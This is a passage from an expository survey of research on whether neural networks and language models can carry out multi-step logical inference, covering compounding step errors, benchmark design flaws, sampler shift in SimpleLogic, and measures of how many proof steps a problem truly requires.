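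In a simple model where a network carries out each step correctly with probability p, independently of the other steps, it completes an n-step proof with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.95, it completes about 86 per cent of three-step proofs but only about 19 per cent of 32-step proofs. A network that does well at its training depths can therefore fail on most 32-step proofs without making any new kind of error. If it guessed at random whenever it failed to complete a proof, its accuracy on a balanced test of 32-step proofs would be about 0.60.

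Within the training range, the model fits the sigmoid version of IMA rather well. With a reliability of 96 per cent per step, it predicts accuracies of 0.98, 0.96 and 0.94 for one, two and three steps, and the sigmoid version scored 0.98, 0.95 and 0.94 on the easy set. But the softmax version scored 0.94, 0.95 and 0.94, with no decline, so the fit may be a coincidence.

The depth experiment also changes the program's length and the number of iterations. A 32-step chain needs 32 rules and a fact, so the program has at least 33 lines, and the 32 lines other than the right rule draw attention away from it as distractors would. With the margin of 4 used earlier, the right rule would get a weight of only 0.63. The network also has to run 33 iterations after running at most four in training.

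The softmax version of IMA held up best on deep chains, while the sigmoid version did best on the hard set. Cingillioglu and Russo attribute the deep-chain result to softmax's sparser weights, which would let less noise into the state at each step. The reversal suggests that depth and distractors hurt these networks in different ways. It also counts somewhat against dilution as the explanation for the hard set, since softmax should suffer from dilution in a 33-line program too.

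In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, depth and width each take the values 5, 10, 15 and 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort stayed level over the whole range. Between the smallest problems and the largest, where both settings are 20, Qwen3.5-27B lost 9 points and DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning lost 13. A problem with a stated depth of 20 may not need twenty steps, but a compounding error of even 1 per cent per step would have lowered the two leading models' scores far more than the tests showed.

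### Chains and distractors up to 128

In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) set out to vary one factor at a time. They tested sixteen open-weight models on two consumer graphics cards. Seven of the models answer directly and nine write out their reasoning first. Each problem is a bare chain of rules with random meaningless names, such as "if X₀ then X₁, if X₁ then X₂". The model is given a starting fact and a question about the last link, which it must answer with True, False or Indeterminate.

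In one part, the chain grows from 1 step to 128, doubling each time. In another, the chain stays at four steps while the number of distractors, which are separate rules about other names as in DeepLogic, grows from 1 to 128. Each setting has 20 prompts. For most models, Islam and colleagues stopped increasing the chain length or the number of distractors once accuracy fell below 0.95.

Long chains caused few errors. At 128 steps, all seven direct-answer models scored 100 per cent. Most of the reasoning models scored 95 or 100, and the lowest scores were 85 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and 70 for a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. By the compounding formula, even 70 per cent over 128 steps implies a reliability of 99.7 per cent per step, far higher than that of DeepLogic's networks.

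But the correct answer to every prompt in these two parts is True, so a program that ignored the prompt and always printed "True" would have scored 100 per cent at every length and every distractor count. The largest direct-answer model, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, did score 100 per cent throughout, and it scored zero in the third part, where the correct answer is never True. Direct-answer models could write at most 128 tokens, so they cannot have written out the reasoning for a 128-step chain. Gemma 3 may have followed the chain internally, but its scores would be the same if it had always answered True. DeepLogic's paired queries prevent a constant answer from scoring 100 per cent. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark needs balanced answers.

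Some of the other scores are more informative, because a model that sometimes fails is at least responding to something in the prompt. Three of the direct-answer models fell below 95 per cent as the number of distractors grew. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 dropped to 90 per cent at 32 distractors, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini dropped to 80 per cent at 128. Among the reasoning models, the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65 per cent at 64 distractors, while the smaller Qwen3.5-9B still scored 100 per cent at 128.

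Together with Zheng and colleagues' results, these suggest that distractors' resemblance to the real rules matters more than their number. Qwen3-32B lost 26 points with twenty distractors that share predicates with the real rules, whereas several smaller models lost nothing with 128 unrelated ones. The comparison is loose because the chain in Islam and colleagues' distractor test has only four steps, their models are different, and a model could again have succeeded by always answering True.

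With 20 prompts, the uncertainty is also large. A score of 20 out of 20 has a 95 per cent confidence interval that reaches down to 84 per cent, and one wrong answer lowers a model's score from 100 to 95 per cent. Islam and colleagues report these intervals and warn against treating their 95 per cent threshold as exact.

Their main result comes from the third part, which gives a five-step chain and a starting fact, then adds a premise that contradicts the chain halfway through, such as "X₂ is false". The expected answer is Indeterminate. Six of the seven direct-answer models never gave it, and the seventh gave it once in 320 attempts. With the fewest distractors, the reasoning models gave it in 8 to 73 per cent of their valid attempts. Islam and colleagues conclude that these models are weakest at handling contradictions.

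The prompt lists the three permitted answers and instructs the model to rely only on the rules, but it doesn't define Indeterminate as "the premises conflict". In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every statement, so True and False are both correct answers. A reader could equally well take Indeterminate to mean that the rules don't reach the last link, which would make it the wrong answer here because they do. Islam and colleagues concede that a response may reflect how a model interprets the labels, and that without other versions of the prompt they can't show whether a model noticed the contradiction.

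The models may well be bad at noticing contradictions, and the position of the contradicting premise did affect some of them. The small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 into Llama gave the expected answer 90 per cent of the time when the premise came last and 55 per cent when it came first, so the convention for answering when premises conflict can't explain all the errors. But several larger models showed no preference or the opposite one, with 20 prompts for each position. One more sentence in the prompt stating that convention would have removed the main doubt.

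### Answers that do not fit

A language model that reasons in writing has a limited number of tokens for its reasoning and answer. Deeper problems need more tokens for both, so a model can fail a deep problem because it runs out of tokens. On a graph of accuracy against depth, this looks the same as a failure to reason. Researchers argued over this issue in 2025, about puzzles rather than logic programs.

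In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size can be increased one step at a time. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. The model had to write out every move, and a simulator checked them. The researchers ran 25 attempts per size and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens.

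Accuracy fell to nearly zero on every puzzle beyond a certain puzzle size. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although most had plenty of their token allowance left. Shojaee and colleagues took this to suggest a basic limit on how far such models can scale up their reasoning.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, replied that the collapse came from the design of the experiment. A move takes about ten tokens to write. Twelve disks need 4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens, but thirteen need about 82,000, which exceeds the 64,000-token limit, so no model could have solved the larger sizes in the required format, however well it reasoned.

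This objection is right about the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those with more than twelve disks. It doesn't explain failures at eight disks, where the full solution takes 255 moves and about 2,550 tokens, 4 per cent of the allowance. Lawsen first assumed that models must rewrite the whole list of moves at every step, which put the limit at six or seven disks, close to where the collapse begins. After readers pointed out that models don't do this, he corrected the limit to twelve or thirteen. He then argued that models cut their answers short before they reach the limit, and cited one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

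Some answers surely ended this way. But an abbreviated list should be correct up to the point where it stops, and Shojaee and colleagues found errors early in the lists, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 with ten. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18 per cent of the eight-disk puzzles when it drew tokens at random from its predicted probabilities. They also ran it at temperature zero, where the model always writes its most probable next token. It still failed at eight disks, so unlucky draws were not the main cause.

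Under the compounding formula, a small, constant error rate per move can produce a steep fall in accuracy as disks are added. A success rate of 18.2 per cent over 255 moves means a reliability of 99.3 per cent per move. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the success rate. The same reliability therefore predicts 43 per cent at seven disks and 3 per cent at nine.

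However, the error rate was not constant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. It solved nearly all five-disk towers, which take 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models have seen fewer examples of the river puzzle in training. Steps in different puzzles are evidently not equally hard, which limits what any graph of accuracy against depth can show.

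To test his explanation, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for fifteen disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for firm figures. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so the result shows that the models can state the procedure. Shojaee and colleagues had already put the procedure in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. The two findings are compatible if the models can state the procedure but can't apply it hundreds of times without an error, which is the kind of failure the compounding formula describes.

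Lawsen also objected, correctly, that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the experiment scored every attempt as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a later re-examination of the two puzzles, makes the same criticism. Shojaee and colleagues now report only sizes below six pairs and point out that the models mostly fail from three pairs on. A generator that runs a solver on every problem, as DeepLogic's does, would have caught the mistake before the models were tested.

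The logic benchmarks have an advantage here because a yes-or-no answer takes one token, so only the reasoning before it can run out of space. Experimenters still differ in how they count attempts that do. Shojaee and colleagues counted unfinished solutions as failures, whereas Islam and colleagues left truncated attempts out of the score. At 128 steps, this left Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft model, with three valid attempts out of twenty. All three were right, so its published accuracy is 100 per cent, but it would be 15 per cent if the truncated attempts counted as wrong. Leaving them out can overstate a model's accuracy if it runs longest on the problems it finds hardest, while counting them as wrong penalises the model for the limited memory of a graphics card.

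## How can a model be nearly perfect in distribution without having learned to infer?

Most of the harder tests described so far used larger problems, but a generator can also keep problems the same size and change only how it samples them. In 2022, BERT, a Transformer pretrained on ordinary text, solved 95.5 per cent of six-step logic problems from the sampler that had produced its training data. It solved 57.3 per cent of six-step problems from another sampler with the same rules, vocabulary and size limits. This result conflicted with evidence from two years earlier.

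### RuleTaker

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, trained a Transformer to draw conclusions from facts and rules in simple English. Their dataset, RuleTaker, came from a generator that works in five steps:

1. Draw up to 16 facts and up to nine rules at random about a few people or animals, such as "Bob is big" and "Big people are rough".
2. Apply the rules until nothing new follows, using negation by failure. Discard programs that are inconsistent, not stratified or not deep enough.
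3. At each depth, choose one proved fact as a true question and negate another to make a false one.
4. Add as many questions about facts that the rules do not prove. Half of these are negated, which makes them true.
5. Turn everything into English with templates.

Each program therefore has as many true questions as false ones. Clark and colleagues made five versions of the dataset with different maximum depths and trained a RoBERTa-large network on each. Every network scored at least 99 per cent on new questions from its own version. The table gives percentage accuracy on the version that goes up to depth five.

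| Depth of question | Trained on depth 0 | Up to 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 57.9 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| 2 | 34.3 | 36.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 23.1 | 71.1 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 43.4 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 37.2 | 97.6 | 99.8 |

The network trained only on depth zero did worse than guessing on deep questions, because it treated every fact not stated outright as false and most of these questions concern facts that the rules prove. A network trained up to depth three scored 98.8 per cent at depth four and 97.6 per cent at depth five, whereas DeepLogic's networks had lost accuracy steadily beyond their training depth.

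Clark and colleagues also tested the network trained up to depth five, without further training, on six rule sets written by people. Two are versions of a textbook puzzle about which birds can fly, and four describe electrical circuits. The network scored between 91.8 and 100 per cent on five of the sets and 76.7 per cent on the largest circuit set. They traced the failures on that set to a kind of question that their generator almost never produces, and warned that such a network can have unexpected blind spots.

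The baseline for these scores is the network trained on depth 0, which can only look facts up. It scored 91.9 per cent on the largest circuit set, 15 points above the fully trained network. The fully trained network led by 11 to 28 points on the other five sets, including both bird sets, where the baseline scored 80 per cent. These leads are evidence of transfer, though weaker evidence than a score above 90 per cent suggests.

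"Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language" concluded that Transformers can reproduce the input-output behaviour of a formal reasoner in its restricted setting. It called them limited "soft theorem provers" and left open whether they were reasoning.

One of their own tests gave a reason for doubt. For each provable fact, they removed one sentence at a time from the program and asked the network again. If the removed sentence occurs in every proof, the answer should change from true to false. Of the 20,549 such cases that the network had first answered correctly, its answer changed in 16,654, or 81 per cent. In the rest, it still answered "true" although the fact could no longer be proved.

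Gaskell, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers*, searched for such failures automatically. They trained a second network to alter RuleTaker problems by deleting sentences, negating the question, or replacing a fact with a rule that derives it from other facts in the program. A symbolic solver recomputed the right answer after each change. The attacks succeeded against RoBERTa-large 28.6 per cent of the time, compared with 10.4 per cent for random changes. The 28.6 per cent is not an error rate on ordinary questions, because the second network was trained to find weak spots, but a network that followed the rules would have answered correctly after both kinds of change.

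Two standard attacks that swap words for synonyms seemed to succeed more than 80 per cent of the time, but their success rates fell to 22 and 10 per cent once the solver had corrected the labels. Most of the swaps had changed the right answer, because synonyms such as "smart" and "intelligent" mean nearly the same thing to a person but are different predicates in a logic program.

### Problems that BERT has the capacity to solve

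Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, designed a problem space called SimpleLogic so that failures could not be blamed on the difficulty of English or the size of the network. It has no variables or negation. Every problem is about Alice and uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150, with up to four rules per adjective and one to three conditions per rule. Answering the query takes at most six steps. In one of the paper's problems, Alice is shiny, tender and lonely, and the query is whether she is dull. Three of the dozens of rules, "If lonely, then tame", "If tame, then friendly" and "If friendly, then dull", prove in three steps that she is.

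They then set BERT's weights by hand to show that it can represent a correct procedure for these problems. The procedure is forward chaining, which starts from the facts and adds whatever the rules allow until nothing new appears. The first layer turns each rule into a vector with places for three conditions and a conclusion, each holding a code for the adjective and a truth value. Rules with fewer conditions get dummy conditions that are always true.

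Every later layer carries out one step of forward chaining in two stages. First, attention compares each condition with the conclusions of all the facts and rules. It gives the condition a truth value between 0.8 and 1 if a matching conclusion is already true, and at most 0.2 otherwise. Then, with s for the sum of the three truth values in a rule, the layer computes a new truth value for the conclusion:

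v = 10 × [ReLU(s − 2.3) − ReLU(s − 2.4)], where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise.

The formula computes an exact "and" even when its inputs are only approximately 0 or 1. If all three conditions hold, s is at least 2.4 and v = 10 × 0.1 = 1. If any fails, s is at most 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2 and v = 0.

A BERT with n layers can solve problems of up to n − 2 steps in this way. The standard version has twelve layers, and with the hand-set weights it solved every problem of up to ten steps. The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not produce them.

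### Two samplers for one set of problems

SimpleLogic has vastly more large rule sets than small ones. If a generator chose uniformly among all possible problems, over 99.99 per cent would have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules, making it useless for training. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote two samplers that vary the problem size.

Rule-Priority first draws the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules. It then fills in the facts and rules at random, picks a random query and computes the answer by forward chaining.

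Label-Priority instead assigns truth values before it creates any rules. It arranges the adjectives in layers and randomly marks each one true or false. Each adjective above the bottom layer gets a rule whose conditions come from the layer below and have the same truth value as the adjective. The sampler then adds random rules, leaving out any that would derive a false adjective from true ones. The true adjectives in the bottom layer become the facts.

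According to Zhang and colleagues, both samplers cover the whole space. They drew 80,000 problems for each depth from each sampler and trained a BERT model on each collection. The table shows each model's accuracy in per cent.

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
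| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |

After training on problems from both samplers, BERT scored 95.6 per cent at depth six on new problems from the same mixture. Zhang and colleagues then altered Label-Priority slightly so that queries had more alternative proofs on average. On these problems the same network scored 80.3 per cent at depth three and 55.2 per cent at depth six.

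Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann (2022), in *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?*, reached a similar view by studying a different problem, inference in restricted fragments of English. They found that Transformers detected valid inferences surprisingly well but appeared to have fitted superficial patterns in the data.

### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

SimpleLogic has no negation, so adding a rule can never spoil a proof. Take a program with k rules and add one more at random. Every query that was provable still is, and some others may have become provable. With the facts and adjectives fixed,

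Pr(query provable | k + 1 rules) ≥ Pr(query provable | k rules).

The number of rules is therefore a statistical feature, which helps predict the label without any inference. In the Rule-Priority data, the answer is true for 49.9 per cent of problems with 38 rules and 92.7 per cent of those with 80. The answer is also more often true when there are more facts. It is more often false when rules have more conditions on average, because such rules are harder to satisfy. These correlations differ in strength between samplers, so a network that uses them loses accuracy when the sampler changes.

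To test whether BERT used the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues made a balanced version of Rule-Priority in which true and false answers are equally common at each rule count. They generated ten times as many problems as they needed, 5.6 million in all, and discarded the surplus in a way that kept the distribution of rule counts the same. Without the extra problems, balancing would have removed most of the problems with many rules, leaving only 339 of the 2,322 with 80 rules. The process took 20 hours on a 40-core machine and balanced only the problems with up to 80 rules, about 90 per cent of the data. Going up to 110 rules would have taken roughly 200 hours.

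Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024) later repeated these experiments in *Reasoning in Transformers*. The table compares the two studies at depth six, in per cent.

| Trained on | Tested on | Zhang and colleagues | Enström and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 95.5 | 95.9 |
| Rule-Priority | Balanced | 88.3 | 89.1 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 57.3 | 50.0 |
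| Balanced | Rule-Priority | 97.0 | 96.9 |
| Balanced | Balanced | 94.4 | 94.1 |
| Balanced | Label-Priority | 68.1 | 57.2 |

The two studies agree to within a point on everything except Label-Priority, where the replication's scores are 7 to 11 points lower. In both studies, the network trained on ordinary Rule-Priority data lost about seven points on the balanced version, and training on balanced data improved scores on Label-Priority.

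Zhang and colleagues say that only the use of rule counts can explain the seven-point loss. That is a little too strong, because balancing also leaves relatively more false queries with many rules, and these may be harder for a network that searches the rules imperfectly. The number of rules also doesn't explain most of the failure. In their figures, balancing closes 11 points of the 38-point gap between the two samplers at depth six. They attribute the rest to statistical features that they did not remove, which is plausible but untested.

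### The cost of removing several features

Removing more features soon becomes expensive. Suppose that a share p of the problems with some combination of features have the answer true, with p above one half. A balanced set of the same size needs half its problems to be false, but the sampler produces them only at the rate 1 − p. The tester therefore has to generate

k = 0.5 / (1 − p)

times as many problems as the final set contains. The next table gives the cost for one combination in the Rule-Priority data.

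| Features fixed | Share of true answers | Times as many problems |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 0.908 | 5.5 |
| 15 facts, 2.65 to 2.75 conditions per rule on average | 0.975 | 20.0 |
| The same, with 58 rules | 0.991 | 55.6 |

The average in the second and third rows counts each fact as a rule with one condition. These figures are lower bounds, since other combinations may be more lopsided. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody can remove all such features at once, and that many may be too complicated to identify.

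This conclusion depends on giving each program a single query. With DeepLogic's paired queries and RuleTaker's balanced questions, no feature of the program alone, including the three in the table, helps predict the label, and no extra problems have to be rejected. SimpleLogic could use the same design. Features that relate the query to the program, such as the number of rules that have the query as their conclusion, could still help predict the label, and the successful attacks on RuleTaker networks suggest that such features matter. The monotonic relation between rules and provability also fails under negation by failure.

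Researchers in program synthesis, where a network writes a program to match examples of inputs and outputs, had run into the same problem earlier. In *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis*, Shin, Kant and colleagues (2019) retrained a leading network that wrote programs for Karel, a simulated robot that moves about a grid and picks up markers. The network solved 73.5 per cent of problems from the usual generator, but only 27.9 per cent when they kept the test programs and drew new grids with an even spread of sizes, walls and markers. It also solved 99 per cent of the loop-free programs in the original test set but only 16 per cent of new programs with a single instruction. In the original data, every program had at least two instructions, at least one of which moved the robot.

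Shin and colleagues retrained the network on evenly spread grids. It then scored between 57 and 80 per cent on a range of narrow test distributions where the original network had often scored below 5. Their method needs someone to list the features to even out. *Creating Synthetic Datasets via Evolution for Neural Program Synthesis* (2020) instead describes an adversarial way of generating training data. This method averaged 62.5 per cent on twelve of Shin and colleagues' test sets, the same as evening out the listed features, compared with 29.6 for the original approach. But evening out the grids brought no clear gain on 36 exercises written for students. When Shin and colleagues trained both networks with varying numbers of examples, the original solved twelve and the retrained one eleven.

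### Does failing on another sampler show that BERT cannot reason?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT has not learned to reason. Part of this conclusion follows strictly. As with renamed DeepLogic programs, changing the sampler does not change the correct answers, so BERT's errors under a new sampler show that it had learned a function other than the correct one. The hand-set weights also rule out the explanation that the problems exceed BERT's capacity.

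BERT may still have made some inferences. The network trained on Rule-Priority scored 96.0 per cent on three-step problems from Label-Priority and 90.4 per cent on four-step ones, far better than it could have done by counting rules. A network that could apply rules for three or four steps, and fell back on statistical features when a problem needed more, would produce much the same pattern. Those features would help it on problems from its own sampler but mislead it on problems from the other, so accuracy would collapse only at the depths where it depended on them. Zhang and colleagues mention the good results at shallow depths, but point out that even there the network never quite reached 100 per cent. It therefore did not learn an exact procedure, though it may have learned an approximate one.

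The network trained on Label-Priority looks much worse. On Rule-Priority it scored 66.9 per cent at one step and 53.0 at two, but 69.2 at six. A network that chained rules should not do better on six steps than on two. Enström and colleagues noticed that deeper problems in this data are more often false, so answering "false" when in doubt would raise the score at those depths. This imbalance also means that 50 per cent is not the right chance level at every depth, so the correction for guessing is only approximate for these figures.

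However, their replication used the same settings and random seeds, and the same kind of network scored 92.5 per cent at one step. How well a network transfers evidently varies from one training run to the next, even when its accuracy in distribution barely changes. Zhang and colleagues report only one figure per table cell, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The samplers may also differ in difficulty. In Label-Priority, a false adjective depends on other false adjectives through several layers, so a search has to follow many promising rules before it can conclude that the query is false. A network with a sound but limited procedure might fail there because the searches are longer. The network trained on Label-Priority scored 99.0 per cent at depth six on those problems, but it may have used features specific to that sampler. Distinguishing these explanations requires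 looking inside the network or supervising its individual steps, and later researchers have done both.

### Learning single steps, and learning to search

Enström and colleagues tried two ways of training on proofs with BART, a Transformer of similar size to BERT that can also generate text. In one, BART learned to write out the whole proof before giving the answer. This did not solve the problem. Trained on Rule-Priority, BART scored 84.5 per cent over all depths on data from the same sampler and 75.2 per cent on Label-Priority. The plain BERT classifier did much better in distribution, at 98.5 per cent.

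In the other, BART only had to name one rule that currently applied. An ordinary program added the rule's conclusion to the facts, rewrote the problem and asked again, until BART answered "true" or "false". The system scored at least 99.8 per cent overall on every test set, whichever sampler supplied the training data. In most of the few faulty steps, BART left out a condition or replaced an adjective such as "fearless" with the synonym "courageous".

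The single-step result shows that a Transformer can learn to pick applicable rules in a way that carries over between samplers. The program keeps track of what has been proved, applies each rule and requests another suggestion if a rule does not apply. BERT had to do all of this in one pass, and that seems to be where it came to rely on statistical features.

Changing the training data alone can improve a model. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small Transformers to find the next step on a path between two points in a directed graph. This amounts to proof search with single-condition rules, such as "If Alice is a mammal, Alice is warm-blooded". When they generated the graphs at random, the goal was usually only one or two steps away, and a model trained on them did badly when it had to look five steps ahead. They then designed a sampler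 that spread the distances evenly and made known shortcuts useless. A model trained on that data was nearly perfect on problems from that sampler and from two others.

They also traced the computation inside the trained network. For each point, the network stored a set of points reachable from it, and each layer joined known paths into longer ones. The distance covered can therefore double with each layer, whereas the BERT with hand-set weights gains one step per layer. This is stronger evidence of a learned procedure than any test score, because it explains why the network should work on untested problems.

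However, a network trained on distances of up to twelve steps could handle thirteen and fourteen but nothing longer. Larger graphs were harder to learn, even when the network had more parameters or could write out intermediate steps. The result still weakens the suggestion that Transformers inevitably learn statistical features instead of inference, although the task is simpler than SimpleLogic, where a rule can have three conditions that must all hold.

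Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, found a similar limit on a harder problem, deciding whether any choice of true and false for the variables satisfies a formula. Like Zhang and colleagues, they first proved by construction that a Transformer can solve their problem, using seven layers and writing out its trials and backtracking. They then trained networks on such written traces. The networks generalised to formulas from other distributions with the same number of variables, a test BERT had failed, but struggled with numbers of variables absent from training.

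### Changing one puzzle at a time

Some later studies alter individual problems instead of changing the sampler. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver has to work out from their statements who is which. A program replaces one statement, or part of one, so that the puzzle has a different solution of similar difficulty. They define a memorisation score as

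accuracy × (1 − consistency),

where consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and 40 of those 90 survive the change, the score is 0.9 × (1 − 40/90) = 0.5.

After Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini were fine-tuned on up to 1,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles of each size, memorisation scores reached about 0.5 on the eight-person training puzzles. Accuracy was close to zero when a puzzle swapped the roles so that knights always lied. Yet training on puzzles with one number of people generally raised accuracy on puzzles with other numbers, including larger ones, even when the models saw only the answers. As fine-tuning continued, Llama 3 8B's memorisation score rose, but its solutions also became more consistent when the puzzles were changed. The model was memorising and learning a more general method at the same time,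 so evidence of one does not rule out the other.

*Logic-RL* (2025) also trains a model on such puzzles, with three to seven people, but uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct solutions it finds itself. The model settled into a stable pattern of exploring possibilities, checking intermediate steps and summarising before answering.

Larger models that write out their reasoning do much better on SimpleLogic-style problems than BERT did. In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested models on problems of up to eleven steps, once with ordinary adjectives and once with random characters in their place. GPT-5 scored 100 per cent on both versions without special training. GPT-4.1, which does no long reasoning before it answers, scored 64 and 65. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 93 per cent with ordinary words and 65 with random characters, although the logic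 was the same. Roy and colleagues counted answers they could not read after several attempts as "false", so formatting errors may explain part of that fall.

Roy and colleagues fine-tuned small models on problems of up to seven steps, and the models' accuracy fell from about 90 per cent on the shallowest problems to about 50 per cent on the deepest. GPT-5 showed no such decline. But they drew both test sets with the same sampler, so their experiment varies the names and the depth without testing the change of sampler that made BERT fail.

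## Does a problem labelled harder need more reasoning?

Many of the depths quoted so far are labels assigned by the generators. A generator builds a five-step proof into a problem and labels it "depth 5", but a solver may find a different proof. Juran and colleagues therefore compare a problem's planted depth, which is the length of the built-in proof, with its number of mandatory steps, which are the inferences that every proof of the query must use.

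### A five-step chain with no mandatory step

In this problem the letters stand for statements:

```
a.
if a then b.
if b then c.
if c then d.
if d then e.
if e then f.

? f
```

Modus ponens lets us infer B from A and "if A then B". Applying it five times gives b, c, d, e and f in turn. If it is the only rule allowed, this is the only proof, and all five steps are needed.

Hypothetical syllogism is a rule that joins implications. From "if A then B" and "if B then C" it infers "if A then C". Once a solver may use it as well, c alone has two proofs:

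- infer b from a, then c from b
- infer "if a then c" from the two implications, then c from a

Each proof takes two steps, and they have no step in common.

In the full chain, a proof merges neighbouring lines until only f remains, so every proof corresponds to one way of bracketing the six lines in pairs. For n implications the number of bracketings is the Catalan number

C(n) = (2n)! / (n! × (n + 1)!),

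which is 2 for n = 2 and 42 for n = 5. Each of the 42 proofs has five steps and uses all six lines, yet no step occurs in all of them. Even the last step varies, because f can come from a, b, c, d or e.

The steps don't have to be done in sequence either. A solver can infer b, "if b then d" and "if d then f" in parallel, then d, then f, which takes three levels instead of five. Saparov and colleagues found that a trained network joins paths in much this way. The same problem has a planted depth of 5, a smallest proof of five steps, a shallowest proof of three levels and no mandatory step.

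A problem without mandatory steps may still be hard. If a query has two unrelated ten-step proofs, no step is mandatory, but a solver still has to complete one proof. Juran and colleagues therefore sort problems without mandatory steps into four groups. In the first, the answer is already a premise, and in the second, a single step reaches it. Re-routed problems can be proved by combining the same premises in several ways. Over-determined problems have several separate sets of premises that are each enough for a proof.

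### Why depth depends on the rules

Any count of steps assumes a set of inference rules, and it changes with the set. Suppose that a solver gains a new rule. All its old proofs still work, and it may have new ones. A step that occurs in every proof under the larger set must therefore have occurred in every proof under the smaller one. If R is the smaller set and R′ the larger,

mandatory steps under R′ ⊆ mandatory steps under R.

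Adding rules can make a mandatory step avoidable, as hypothetical syllogism did in the chain, but it can never make an avoidable step mandatory. A step found to be avoidable is therefore avoidable for every solver that has at least the stated rules, but a step found to be mandatory may be avoidable for a solver with more rules. Juran and colleagues measured this effect by adding rules that fuse two steps into one. The average number of mandatory steps fell from 11.1 to 8.7, but the ranking of the problems stayed largely the same (rank correlation 0.83).

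Checking for mandatory steps takes less computation than listing all the proofs. A mandatory step occurs in every proof, so the program only needs to test the steps of the first proof it finds. It forbids each of these steps in turn and derives everything that still follows. For the chain, this takes five checks, however many proofs exist.

### What existing datasets require

Juran and colleagues translated several datasets into logics with declared rules, then applied these measures. ProofWriter is a successor to RuleTaker, and FLD×2 is a corpus of planted proofs. ZebraLogic consists of grid puzzles whose clues determine who has which attribute, and each measurement concerns one cell of a grid. In Blocksworld, a solver plans how to stack blocks, and a mandatory step is an action that every plan must contain. The table gives averages per problem.

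| Dataset | Stated depth | Steps in the smallest proof | Mandatory steps | Problems with no mandatory step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, depth 5 | 5 | 5.05 | 4.74 | 0.7% |
| ProofWriter, all depths | 2.5 | 2.52 | 2.35 | 19% |
| FLD×2, depth 5 | 5 | 3.08 | 2.08 | 18% |
| FLD×2, all depths | 2.0 | 1.65 | 0.98 | 40% |
| ZebraLogic cells | none | at most 3.48 | 0.84 | 71% |
| Blocksworld plans | none | 7.6 | 6.3 | 0% |

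ProofWriter's depth labels are reliable. The dataset defines depth by the shallowest proof, so the labels necessarily match that proof's depth. Nearly all the proof steps are also mandatory, which the definition does not guarantee. The dataset's weakness is that between 85 and 90 per cent of the facts in its programs go unused, and its depth-5 questions use only 42 different combinations of rule types.

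A depth-5 problem in FLD×2 requires about two steps. Part of the gap arises because FLD×2 counts applying a general statement to an individual as a step and Juran and colleagues do not. Without those steps the stated depth is 4.35, still more than twice the number of required steps. The choice of rules doesn't explain the rest, because the number of required steps fell further, to 1.37, when Juran and colleagues used FLD×2's own rules, including contraposition (from "if A then B" to "if not B then not A"). These figures leave out the 35 per cent of depth-5 problems that their rules could not derive, some of which may require more steps.

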